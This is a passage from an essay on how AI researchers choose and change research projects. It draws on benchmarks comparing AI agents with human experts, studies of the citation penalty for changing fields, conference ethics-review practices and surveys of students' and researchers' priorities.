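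Newer evidence suggests that this is only partly right. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and human experts the same eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, which kept differences in programming skill from affecting the comparison. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task, and the models were compared with the best expert attempt.

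The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score as that best attempt in less than half the computing time, making it 2.3 times as efficient. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only about every 15 months.

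The experts still did better at judging whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human participants began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Researchers can learn the habit of checking by doing a replication study. But it would be easy to train or instruct a model to check its results too, so the advantage may not last.

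None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so this result doesn't show that people are better at invention. The tasks came with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score available, so 0.54 probably understates how well the model would compare under equal conditions.

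*TasteVal* didn't test the choice of problem, which is the part of research taste that matters most for deciding whether a project does good. *IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer, comparing more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the work that human researchers in the same four areas went on to do. The agents fell well short, and generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap. They were better at finding the directions people were pursuing than at turning them into concrete approaches. But the benchmark rewards resemblance to what people did, so an excellent idea that nobody had tried would count as a failure. It also can't show whether the problems people chose were good for the world.

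Skill at designing experiments with quick, clear feedback will probably lose value first. Choosing problems, noticing that a benchmark measures the wrong thing, and finding out from affected people what an audit should examine are likely to hold their value longer. This prediction rests mostly on how hard those skills are to score, because nobody has yet properly compared people and AI on them. 80,000 Hours also recommends skills that are useful in almost any field, including applying AI to real problems, making decisions and managing people.

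All of this makes long training riskier. The 10% improvement made up for a year of training because it lasted ten years. If the advantage halves every year, the gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on never add up to more than 20% of a year's work. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about spending eight years in medical school. In the interview highlights that Qureshi (2026) published, Todd advises moving to whichever skills are most valuable at the time instead of looking for a permanent answer.

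AI can also reduce the loss from waiting. If AI agents did most of the coding for the replication study and it took three months instead of a year, that loss would fall from 21.9 units to about 5.5. Assuming a 30% loss from switching and certain learning, waiting would then be worthwhile if at least just over one and a quarter years remained, compared with five before. With a 10% chance of learning, more than twelve years would still have to remain.

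## What publication records show about changing direction

The newcomer's 30% loss from switching projects was invented, but publication records give some idea of what happens to researchers who pivot, or move into work unlike their earlier work. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues analysed 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015 and found that the further researchers moved, the fewer citations their new papers received.

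### Measuring the distance of a move

Hill and colleagues measure a pivot by the journals a paper cites. They count how often it cites each journal, and do the same for everything the author published in the previous three years. The two sets of counts form two lists of numbers, and the size of the pivot is:

pivot size = 1 − cosine similarity of the two lists

Suppose a researcher's recent papers cited journal A four times, journal B three times and journal C never. A new paper cites A never, B three times and C four times. To get the cosine similarity, you multiply the two lists of counts entry by entry and add up the results (0 + 9 + 0 = 9), then divide by the product of the lists' lengths. Each length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the similarity is 9 ÷ 25 = 0.36 and the pivot size is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. A paper that cites the same journals in the same proportions scores 0, and one that cites only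 new journals scores 1. A paper with several authors gets the average of their scores.

Some COVID-19 papers from 2020 illustrate the scale. A researcher who had studied a related coronavirus in camels scored 0.18, and one who had worked on HIV and influenza vaccines scored 0.51. Another, who had modelled crime patterns and turned to forecasting the epidemic, scored 0.95.

A paper counts as a hit if it is among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The pattern extends beyond hits. Papers with the smallest pivots received about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, and those with the largest received about 55% fewer. Among 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018, journals eventually published nearly all of those with the smallest pivots but only two-thirds of those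 with the largest. Patents also cited papers with large pivots less often, so the disadvantage seems to extend to practical use.

Hill and colleagues divide research into 22 broad fields and estimate that a researcher who switches to a new one is about 40% less likely to write a highly cited paper. Applying that figure to AI is risky because computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and the database treats each year's proceedings as a separate journal. Someone who has cited the same conference for years can therefore appear to change direction without changing topic. Ten of the 153 fields in the study showed no penalty, and the three largest of those were small areas of computing. But the larger areas of computer science showed the usual penalty, and the penalty also appeared when the team compared the fields of the cited papers instead of their journals.

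### Does moving cause the loss?

Researchers whose work is going badly may be more likely to change topic, and they might have had few hits even if they had stayed. To allow for this, Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's papers with other papers by the same person. Across all researchers publishing in 2010, papers with a pivot of size 1 had a hit rate 7.8 percentage points lower than papers with a pivot of size 0. Within one researcher's own work, the difference was 5.3 points. In a second sample, limited to authors with several papers in the same journal and field, comparing papers by the same person reduced the difference from 7.5 points to 4.1. Roughly a third to almost half of the difference therefore comes from which researchers change topic, rather than from the change itself.

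Some of the rest may depend on who reads the paper. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* points out that specialising makes a researcher more visible within a particular community, and someone who leaves that community has to become known again. Comparing papers by the same author in the same journal reduced the 4.1 points only to 3.1, so publishing in less prominent journals can't be the whole explanation. Even within one journal, readers may know an author for one topic and skip their paper on another.

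Hill and colleagues also studied researchers whose reason for changing direction had little to do with their own ability. When a journal retracts a paper, people who had been building on it may need a new direction. The team identified 18,505 researchers who had cited a later-retracted paper at least twice, excluding anyone who had written one of the retracted papers. Compared with similar researchers who had cited other papers from the same journals and years, they made slightly larger pivots after the retraction (by 0.037), and their hit rate fell by 0.7 points.

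This is better evidence of cause and effect, but the increase in pivot size seems too small to explain the whole fall in hit rates. If it did, a pivot of size 1 would lower a researcher's hit rate by 0.7 ÷ 0.037 = 19 points, and most researchers' hit rates are far below 19% to begin with. The retractions probably hurt these people in other ways too, for example by making everything on the topic look less reliable. The problem is worse in a smaller test of 843 psychologists who had relied on findings that later failed to replicate. Their hit rate fell by 1.5 points and their pivots grew by only 0.014, so a pivot of size 1 would have to lower the hit rate by more than 100 points, which is impossible.

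COVID-19 gave researchers a reason to move towards a topic. The team found about 95,500 papers on it from 2020. These were too recent to judge by citations, so the team used the past hit rate of the journals that published them. Researchers who pivoted further still published in less-cited journals, whether or not they had large teams, new collaborators or grants. But this pattern held in only 60% of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with 89% for other papers that year. Some fields may be more welcoming to outsiders in an emergency, or many may have had too few COVID-19 papers to show a clear pattern.

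The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, had an evaluator review an earlier version of the paper. According to *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025), the evaluator praised the data and their broad applicability, but thought the paper should say more about the benefits of pivoting. The evaluator also questioned the use of journals instead of fields, and suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain the results.

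The published supplement partly answers two of these points. The penalty is similar whether citations are counted over two, five or ten years, so slow recognition is unlikely to explain it unless recognition takes longer than a decade. The penalty also remains when the analysis uses fields instead of journals. The complaint about benefits is harder to answer, because a study that scores papers one at a time can't show what a field gains when an outsider brings in a method that others then use. Large pivots did tend to combine sources that other papers rarely cite together. A Nature editorial on the study argued that science should encourage and reward people willing to explore, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*. If the penalty comes partly from how other scientists treat outsiders, a paper with fewer citations isn't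 necessarily a worse one.

### Changing direction at the start

Hill and colleagues found a penalty for changing direction even in the first years of a career, although people often tell beginners that they have little to lose. In the papers from 2010, the penalty for a pivot of size 1 was 6.4 points at the start of a career and rose by about 0.1 points, or 1.6%, with each further year.

That increase is small compared with the effect of distance. On these figures, a pivot of 0.2 leads to a drop of 1.3 points at the start of a career and 1.5 points ten years later, while a pivot of 0.8 leads to a drop of 5.2 points even at the start. Someone who delays a modest change for a few years loses little, as long as the two topics don't drift further apart.

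Even whether the penalty grows or shrinks over a career is uncertain. When the team compared papers by the same person, among authors who had each published exactly five papers in the previous three years, the penalty was largest for beginners. It was 5.0 points in the first three years of a career, 3.7 in years four to nine, and 3.1 after that. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and people who publish five papers within their first three years are not typical beginners. Still, the figures don't support the idea that early pivots carry no penalty.

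A researcher's first project can't count as a pivot on this measure, because there are no earlier papers to compare it with. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines an earlier step, from one degree to the next. It covers 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at a large American research university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject. The team used the words in about 10 million abstracts to measure the distance between subjects. The average pivot was about as large as a move from physics to astronomy.

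After allowing for grades, test scores and other characteristics, an average pivot lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points from a base of 15%, about the same effect as a 0.06-point drop in undergraduate grade average on a four-point scale. Among students who enrolled, those who had made an average pivot were 10.7% less likely to graduate at any given time than those who had not pivoted, which usually means that they took longer or left. They did not publish noticeably less, and other researchers cited them about as often. But the team assumed that the 28% of students for whom it found no author record had never published, and errors in that assumption could hide a difference.

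Applicants might be able to reduce the penalty with a reference from someone in the new field. The estimated admission penalty was 74% smaller for applicants who had one. That difference could easily be chance on the main measure of distance, though it was statistically significant on the two alternatives. Xiang and colleagues also warn that the results for enrolled students may understate the difficulty, because the pivoters who got in had already been selected more harshly. All the data come from one university, and they don't show whether pivoting slows graduation or whether people who are less attached to a subject tend both to pivot and to graduate more slowly.

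### Why studies of topic switching seem to disagree

Other teams have studied whole careers instead of single papers. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, drew a network of each physicist's papers, joining any two that shared a reference, and treated each dense cluster as a topic. They then calculated how often a physicist's consecutive papers belonged to different clusters. The physicists who published the most over their careers switched topics less than average in their first twelve years and more than average after that. Those with the most citations per paper switched less than average at every stage.

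This does not prove that early switching harms a career. The journal version of *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* suggests that some beginners switch because their topic is dull or too hard to make progress in, and that staying would not have helped them. The main analysis covered only the 3,420 physicists with at least 50 papers in one publisher's journals, or 1.4% of those in the data, though the results were similar for people with at least 20.

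Success may also keep researchers in their current area. In *Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact*, Yang, Ke and colleagues (2023) found that the more citations physicists had received, the less likely they were to enter a new area in their next paper. Among physicists with similar early citations, how often they changed areas in their first ten years was almost unrelated to how well they did later.

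Yang and colleagues then measured separately how often researchers change topics and how far they move. A paper counts as exploratory if it covers an area missing from the author's previous five papers, and the distance between two topics depends on how often papers combine them. "Conservative adventurers" change topics often but stay close to what they know. Only about 14% of physicists fit this description, because most who change topics often also move far.

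The team split each career at a chosen year and compared the work before and after, weighting the groups so that their earlier citations and output were similar. When the split was at year four, the conservative adventurers' later papers received 19% more citations than those of physicists who moved rarely but far. Compared with all the other physicists, the advantage was about 10%. It appeared for every split between years two and fifteen, and also in chemistry and biomedicine. Weighting can't correct for unrecorded factors, such as a good mentor who knows which nearby problems are ripe. Scientists who switched sharply to this pattern also did better afterwards, but a promising new idea could have caused both the switch and the improvement.

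A third group of researchers studied "hot streaks", runs of high-impact work close together in a career. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, used Zeng and colleagues' method to find the topics of 20,040 scientists. They measured how widely each scientist's attention was spread with a quantity called entropy:

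spread = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …) ÷ log n

Here p₁ is the share of papers on the first topic, p₂ the share on the second, and n the number of papers. The result is 0 if all the papers are on one topic and 1 if each is on a different one. Scientists tended to spread their work widely before a hot streak and to concentrate it once the streak began. A period of exploring followed by a period of focus was 19.2% more likely to coincide with the start of a streak than expected by chance. Exploring without then focusing was less likely than expected to coincide with one, as was focusing without exploring first.

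The advice to explore and then focus is hard to follow, because a scientist can't tell at the time which period of exploring will end in a streak. It may help a little to know that the topic people settled on was less likely to be the latest, the most cited or the most popular of those they had tried.

These studies' findings conflict less than their headlines suggest, because each study defines "switching" differently. For example, two researchers might each write ten papers, one alternating between topics A and B and the other writing five on A and then five on B. In the table, the two topics are assumed to share no journals, and the first five papers to have appeared within three years.

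| Measure | Alternates between A and B | Five papers on A, then five on B |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues: share of steps to a different topic | 100% | 11% |
| Yang and colleagues: share of papers after the first that enter a new area | 11% | 11% |
| Hill and colleagues: pivot size of the sixth paper | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Liu and colleagues: spread over all ten papers | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The first researcher switches constantly and the second hardly ever by Zeng and colleagues' measure, but the second makes the bigger move by Hill and colleagues' measure. Yang and colleagues' frequency and Liu and colleagues' spread don't distinguish between them. The findings that frequent switchers do well and that distant moves do badly can therefore both be true.

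In the two studies that measure how far researchers move from their earlier topics, larger moves are associated with fewer citations. The other studies don't contradict this, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that trying several topics helps mainly those who then settle on one. For the newcomer, this would favour trying an audit and an interpretability problem in the first few years over moving from AI to an unrelated subject.

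### Citations and benefit

All of this evidence concerns attention, which doesn't show whether work does good or harm. Other researchers may cite a method because it makes surveillance cheaper, and a safety test that one company adopts may do a great deal of good with hardly any citations. If a pivot leads someone into harmful work, a lower hit rate may even be a good thing. The records can help researchers estimate how much influence they might lose by moving, but not whether that influence would be beneficial.

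The records also leave out many people. Hill and colleagues included only researchers with at least five works, and Yang and colleagues only those with at least ten papers. People who left research after a failed switch would often be missing, as would people who left after staying with a bad topic, so both switching and staying look safer than they are. Many AI researchers also move to companies that publish little, and in these data a successful move can look like the end of a career.

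Most of the papers appeared before researchers could use AI to write code or survey an unfamiliar literature. These tools probably make it quicker to learn a new field's methods, but they may do less to replace the contacts and reputation a researcher leaves behind. If everyone can enter a field more easily, a newcomer will also face more competition there. The penalty for changing direction could have fallen or risen since, and publication records will take years to show which.

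### How easily an early choice can be reversed

Even a large penalty needn't stop someone from leaving a project that does harm. Suppose, as a rough assumption, that the newcomer loses the same share of a project's value as Hill and colleagues' field-switchers lost of their chance of a hit, about 40%. Moving from a project worth v to one worth w does more good if:

0.60 × w > v, or w > 1.67 × v

If the newcomer is building the interpretability tool and becomes convinced that "present harms" is right, the tool is worth −5 a year and the audit is worth 0.60 × 20 = 12, so moving is clearly better. If "lost benefits" turns out to be right, the tool is worth 5 and the assistant method is worth 0.60 × 30 = 18, so moving is still better. The penalty would change the decision only if the current project already did good and the new one was less than 1.67 times as valuable.

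However, the newcomer bears the penalty, while other people get most of the benefits of moving. Someone who needs a well-cited paper to get the next job may find it hard to leave a project even after deciding that it does harm. The first project is therefore harder to leave in practice than in theory, especially if the alternative is in a distant field. A newcomer with doubts about a project could make leaving easier by writing one paper with someone in the field they might move to. That would give them a collaborator there and possibly a reference, and would make the move a smaller change from their earlier work.

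## How AI researchers actually decide what to work on

The newcomer in the example compares four projects under three worldviews before starting any of them. It is hard to tell how many real researchers do anything similar, because most of the evidence is the reasons people gave in papers, surveys and interviews, and people may leave out their real reasons or not know them. A few studies look instead at what researchers did.

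### What authors write about benefits and harms

In their papers, researchers usually explain why a project matters without mentioning a social need. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined the 100 most cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. In 68% of the papers, authors mentioned no social need that the work might meet. In 17% they named a need without explaining how the work would help, and in 15% they made at least some argument for the connection. Authors mentioned possible harm in two papers and discussed it in only one. They emphasised performance in 96% of the papers, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%.

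These papers show what authors thought would persuade reviewers, which is how Birhane and colleagues read them, but they are weaker evidence of why anyone chose a project. A student might take on a topic because her supervisor had a grant for it, then justify it in the introduction by a gain in accuracy. Conference papers are also short, so a researcher who had thought hard about misuse might leave it out to make room for another experiment. Between the late 2000s and the late 2010s, the share of these papers with an author from a company rose from 24% to 55%, so employers may have had a growing say in what people worked on, although affiliations don't show who chose the topic.

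In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its "broader impact", covering both good and bad consequences for society. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. In about 10% of the papers, the authors effectively declined to write one, for example by putting "Not applicable". The figure was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The average statement was 169 words long.

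Ashurst and colleagues found at least one word meaning "negative" in 80% of the statements and at least one meaning "positive" in 90%. They call these counts a crude measure, and a remark about false negatives in a medical test could presumably have counted as a mention of harm. But even if only 40% of the statements mentioned a harm, that would be far above the 2% in Birhane and colleagues' sample. Many authors could apparently think of a possible harm once a conference asked them to.

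*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) is a close reading of 300 broader impact statements. Researchers discussed bias or fairness in 24% of their statements, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10%, and jobs or productivity in 6%. These figures cover both benefits and harms, since a method can protect privacy or threaten it. Some researchers listed only benefits, and some stated that their work had no negative effects.

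One team wrote that its method improved on existing ones without adding a radically new ability, so it was unlikely to make misuse easier. This counterfactual argument is reasonable if the improvement really is small. But a hundred teams can each make a small improvement and together produce a large change that none of them mentions in its statement.

Researchers didn't necessarily put much thought into the broader impact statements that NeurIPS required with paper submissions in 2020. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper to the conference. Most spent less than two hours on the statement, and over 75% of those who had submitted believed that reviewers ignored it. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one respondent said. Others valued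 having to think about the impact of their work. The requirement probably influenced few researchers' choice of project, because the statement was due when the work was already finished.

The conference rarely acted on ethical concerns that year. It received more than 9,000 submissions and sent 13 to ethics advisers, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). It rejected four of the 13 and accepted seven on the condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

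NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021, and in 2025 it told authors they didn't need a separate section on broader impacts. The checklist still includes a question about whether the paper discusses positive and negative effects on society, and authors who answer "No" or "N/A" should explain why. *Mechanism-Aware Ensemble Conditioning for Data-Limited Emulation of Extreme Events* (2026) answers "N/A", and its whole explanation is "There is no societal impact of the work performed." This single example doesn't show what most authors do, but it shows that authors can answer the question with very little effort.

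ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for language processing conferences, also expects authors to discuss their work's possible effects on society. Under the policy in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), each accepted paper appears with its completed checklist, so readers can at least see the authors' answers.

### What authors change after an ethics complaint

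A better test of whether ethical concerns affect research is what people do when somebody raises one. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied submissions to ICLR, a large AI conference that publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. They found 2,498 submissions from 2022 to 2026 that a reviewer had flagged for ethical concerns, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They then found 446 later versions of those 1,857 papers and compared each with the original.

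In 217 cases, the authors had changed nothing related to the complaint. In 153, they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a paragraph about limitations. In the other 76 cases (17%), they had changed the methods or procedures. Some had removed details that identified people, obtained consent, restricted access to data, or added safety tests.

The team also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often conceded part of a criticism while the reviewer could still raise the paper's score, then dropped the concession when they submitted the paper elsewhere. Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so authors could reasonably expect that the next reviewers wouldn't mention it. Only three authors agreed to an interview. One said peer reviews are "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared the process to tossing a coin.

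The 17% could overstate the influence of ethics complaints, because some authors may have changed their methods for other reasons. It could also understate that influence, because the team found no later version of 1,411 of the papers. Some authors may have abandoned their projects because of the complaint, which would be a bigger change than any the study recorded. Some complaints may also have needed no response. Of the 25 papers the team chose for variety, six had authors who were already following the practice in question.

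### Who studies social questions

Publication records show what researchers worked on without relying on the reasons they gave. In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) analysed 101,919 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. They used a language model to extract each paper's main research question and a classifier trained on hand-labelled sentences to decide whether the question concerned society. About 12% of the questions did. The category includes work on fairness, safety and privacy, and attempts to apply AI to problems such as disease or misinformation, so it covers researchers pursuing benefits as well as those worried about harms.

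Teams that included a social scientist or humanities scholar but no natural or medical scientist addressed a question about society in 35% of their papers, compared with 8% for teams made up entirely of computer scientists and engineers. This doesn't prove that adding a sociologist changes what a team studies, because someone who already wants to study discrimination has a good reason to look for a sociologist.

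Computer scientists nevertheless now produce most of this work. Markus and colleagues also counted sentences about ethical or social concerns in each paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion. Teams of computer scientists alone wrote 49.0% of those sentences in 2014 and 71.2% in 2024, while the share from teams with social scientists or humanities scholars fell from 25.7% to 3.8%. Markus and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including changing norms in computer science and a general shift from basic to applied research, but their data can't show which is right. A team might choose a healthcare problem because it wants to help patients, because a hospital offered it data, or because a funder had money for medical AI.

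### Making funding depend on a statement of risks

By the time reviewers see a paper, the researchers have usually collected the data and run most of the experiments. Stanford University tried to intervene earlier. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of the university's Ethics and Society Review, which covered 41 proposals to a large AI funding programme. Applicants had to describe the main risks their project posed to society and explain how they would reduce them. The programme first selected proposals on merit, as usual. A panel of academics from fields including computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology then reviewed the selected proposals, and the programme released no money until that review was complete.

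The panel could point out further risks, suggest collaborators or, in rare cases, recommend against funding. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, dual use, and who was represented in the data. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of an AI system meant to stop students dropping out, which might learn to focus on the students who are easiest to keep instead of those most at risk. The researchers could respond by bringing in someone who studies inclusive education and testing whether the system works equally well for different groups.

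In a survey afterwards, 58% of researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The panel had asked every applicant for a large grant for at least one further exchange, but only 29% of applicants for small grants. Some researchers may therefore have changed their plans while writing the statement, before anyone commented on it.

The review's effect is uncertain because there was no control group. Some researchers might have made the same changes without it, and those who hope for more money from a programme have a reason to speak well of its rules. Bernstein and colleagues used interviewers from outside the panel and the funding programme, which may have made it easier for researchers to be frank. A stronger test would assign proposals to the review at random and ask outsiders to compare the resulting research plans.

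The 58% and the 17% of ICLR authors who changed their methods measure different things, so comparing them can't show that early review works better, though it may well do so. Bernstein and colleagues asked researchers whether the review had influenced them, while Nishi and colleagues looked for changes in the papers themselves. Many ICLR authors might also have said that reviewers had influenced them.

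The Stanford panel mostly affected how people carried out a project they had already chosen, but a change in design can be enough to change a project's sign. With the original credences, openly publishing the assistant method has an expected value of −10.25. The limited release to vetted hospitals and laboratories scored −5, 0 and +24 under the three worldviews, so its expected value is:

0.40 × (−5) + 0.35 × 0 + 0.25 × 24 = 4

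A panel that persuaded the newcomer to restrict access would have turned a harmful project into a mildly good one without changing the topic.

### Pay and moral concern

Students often have to weigh moral concerns against the need for a job. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Most of the analysis covers the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated. The survey was about choosing an employer rather than a research topic, but employers often decide what their researchers work on. Respondents ranked six considerations and could add one of their own.

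| Consideration | Average rank (1 = most important) |
|---|---|
| Pay | 2.31 |
| Professional development | 3.26 |
| Work–life balance | 3.38 |
| Location | 3.47 |
| Workplace culture | 4.09 |
| Ethical concerns | 5.01 |

Someone who ranks ethics below pay when comparing acceptable jobs could still refuse to build weapons. To see whether concerns affected behaviour, Abdalla and colleagues compared what respondents said they worried about with the companies they had applied to. For instance, if someone worried about privacy had applied to a company with a record of violating it, the survey showed them examples of what the company had done.

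Only 55% of the people in this position said explicitly that they were now less likely to apply. About a fifth of those who wouldn't change their minds said prestige and salary mattered more. Others thought companies that did such things were impossible to avoid, and one respondent would accept an internship even "from Satan" to avoid homelessness.

Students also commonly argued that somebody else would do the job if they didn't, and 80,000 Hours once made a similar argument. None of the students whom Abdalla and colleagues quote tried to estimate how much difference it would make if they refused.

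The sample is small, and people who complete unpaid surveys tend to be more socially engaged than average, so the typical student may care even less about ethics than these results suggest. But respondents underestimated how much others in their field cared. For example, 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that violates privacy, but only 1% thought that strong concern was typical of the field. Newcomers with doubts about a project may therefore have more colleagues who share them than they think, and could find out by mentioning those doubts.

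### Time, money and supervisors

Even researchers who have chosen to work on safety or ethics can't always study what they think matters. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 of them and interviewed 17 about research that collects data directly from people, such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork. Respondents generally valued such research more than their own practice would suggest. The study is about methods, not whole projects, but some harms, such as emotional dependence on an AI system, are hard to study without involving people.

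Respondents rated how much each obstacle had affected them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (highly). Lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, compared with 1.8 for difficulty finding participants and about 0.9 for the effect on their careers. One interviewee had planned a study of how people's brains respond when they work with AI, at an estimated cost of $300,000, but had to give it up after losing a grant. Another estimated that computational work costs less than $1,000 per paper.

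Differences like this can decide the choice, though the newcomer's table covers only values and forecasts. Suppose the public audit required interviews with several hundred people affected by the system, while the interpretability tool needed little computing. A student with a small grant might build the tool even with a credence of 0.90 in "present harms".

Supervisors restrict the choice further. Several interviewees said that their mentors or institutions opposed research with people or saw little value in it. One doctoral student described an adviser who only wanted to improve benchmark scores and achieve AGI. The student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the PhD look like ordinary AI research. An adviser's preferences may still affect a student's choices after the PhD, because researchers who move far from their early work tend to be cited less.

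Reputation also mattered to some people. One theorist avoided studies with human participants, fearing that colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research and not accept her as a theoretical researcher. Career worries scored low on average in the survey, but they could still be decisive for a few people. Others simply disliked how messy human data is, a preference that has little to do with which harms are worst.

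Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from people who had attended one AI safety and ethics conference, and those who agreed to an interview were probably more interested than most in research with people. The interviews are good evidence that supervisors and costs sometimes override a researcher's own judgement, but they can't show how often.

### How beginners in mathematics are reacting to AI

AI's progress may also affect whether people stay in research. Mathematics is a useful comparison because AI systems have recently solved many of its open problems. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 early-career mathematicians between 17 September and 8 October 2026. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. 69.9% said they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics over the previous couple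 of months.

That figure doesn't show how far it fell. Someone who went from 95% to 90% gave the same answer as someone who went from 95% to 10%. The survey spread through departmental mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond. Brandenberger and colleagues describe the survey as an informal check on the mood. Nearly all the responses came before OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems on 6 October, and answers might have been gloomier a week later.

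Money was a common theme in the written comments. Several people feared that universities would hire fewer mathematicians if AI could do similar work for less, and one compared $2,000 of AI use with a $40,000 grant for a postdoctoral researcher. Others worried more about whether they would still enjoy the work. One said they might prefer to leave mathematics if it came to depend on using AI as much as possible, even if they could compete with their peers that way.

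One person was considering moving into AI safety, but only if they became worried enough about existential risk and believed they could make a difference. Another planned to continue with mathematics for now and be ready to change careers later.

Early-career AI researchers may react differently, since progress that threatens a mathematician's job can increase demand for people who can build or test AI systems. But they also have reason to wonder how long their skills will remain valuable. If many of them respond as the mathematicians did, job prospects could change their plans within months, whichever projects they believe do good.

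### Whether anyone uses the formal rules

None of these studies found people choosing a project by maximising expected choiceworthiness, minimising regret, or following any other formal rule for moral uncertainty, but they weren't designed to detect this, so some people may do it. In a related 2022 study cited by Abdalla and colleagues, Hedayati-Mehdiabadi gave hypothetical dilemmas to students on a computing ethics course. The students had learned about several ethical theories, but few referred to any when deciding what to do.

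Some people reason in ways that resemble parts of the formal methods. A student who would provide a military with cloud computing but not help to develop weapons is treating weapons work as almost forbidden. The mathematician who would move into AI safety under certain conditions has a plan for responding to new evidence. These judgements are informal and don't use numbers, but they may work well enough. None of the studies compared people who used a formal rule with people who didn't, so they provide no evidence that the rules lead to better projects.

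The explicit rules that researchers have proposed for choosing topics have aims other than judging whether a project does good or harm. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) recommends topics that first appeared within the last three years, are growing at least 2.5-fold a year, have already reached several conferences, and have clear founding papers. Following this advice may help a newcomer find readers, but none of the four conditions concerns a topic's benefits or harms.

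O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, come closer to asking what would do good. They were concerned that newcomers, among others, might follow the most visible laboratories and neglect more useful work, though they didn't test whether newcomers do this. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical safety research, and 53 took part. For each area, the experts rated how much solving its main problems would reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, and how much progress $10 million could bring in two years. Both scales ran from 1 to 5, and the team multiplied the averages:

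promise = importance × tractability

The top area, which includes research on how new abilities emerge as models grow, scored 21.25 out of 25, the product of its average ratings for importance (5.00) and tractability (4.25). Only three people rated its importance and four its tractability, so one more rating could have changed its rank.

A score on this scale cannot fall below 1, because neither rating can. Research that made severe harm more likely would still get a positive score, as would the assistant method that scores −40 under "loss of control". A newcomer could use the ranking to find problems that experts think are worth solving, but would have to judge separately whether a project might make things worse.

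## Four cases in which the sign was disputed

Surveys can show that researchers disagree about harm, but not how individual researchers decided what to do about it. Four recent disputes are documented well enough to follow that reasoning. They concern a method for training AI assistants, jobs at frontier AI companies, protections for AI systems, and the leadership of a small research organisation.

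These four cases show what the two sides disagreed about and whether later events narrowed the disagreement. Because there are only four and they were hand-picked, they can't show how often such disputes arise or which way of deciding works best. They also leave out people who changed their minds quietly. Most of the people in these cases fear loss of control over AI, and several have worked together, so we learn little from them about researchers who worry mainly about present harms.

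### Training assistants from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) resembles the newcomer's method for making assistants obedient. Developers train a "reward model" to predict people's ratings of an assistant's answers, then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and it later became a key part of training assistants such as ChatGPT.

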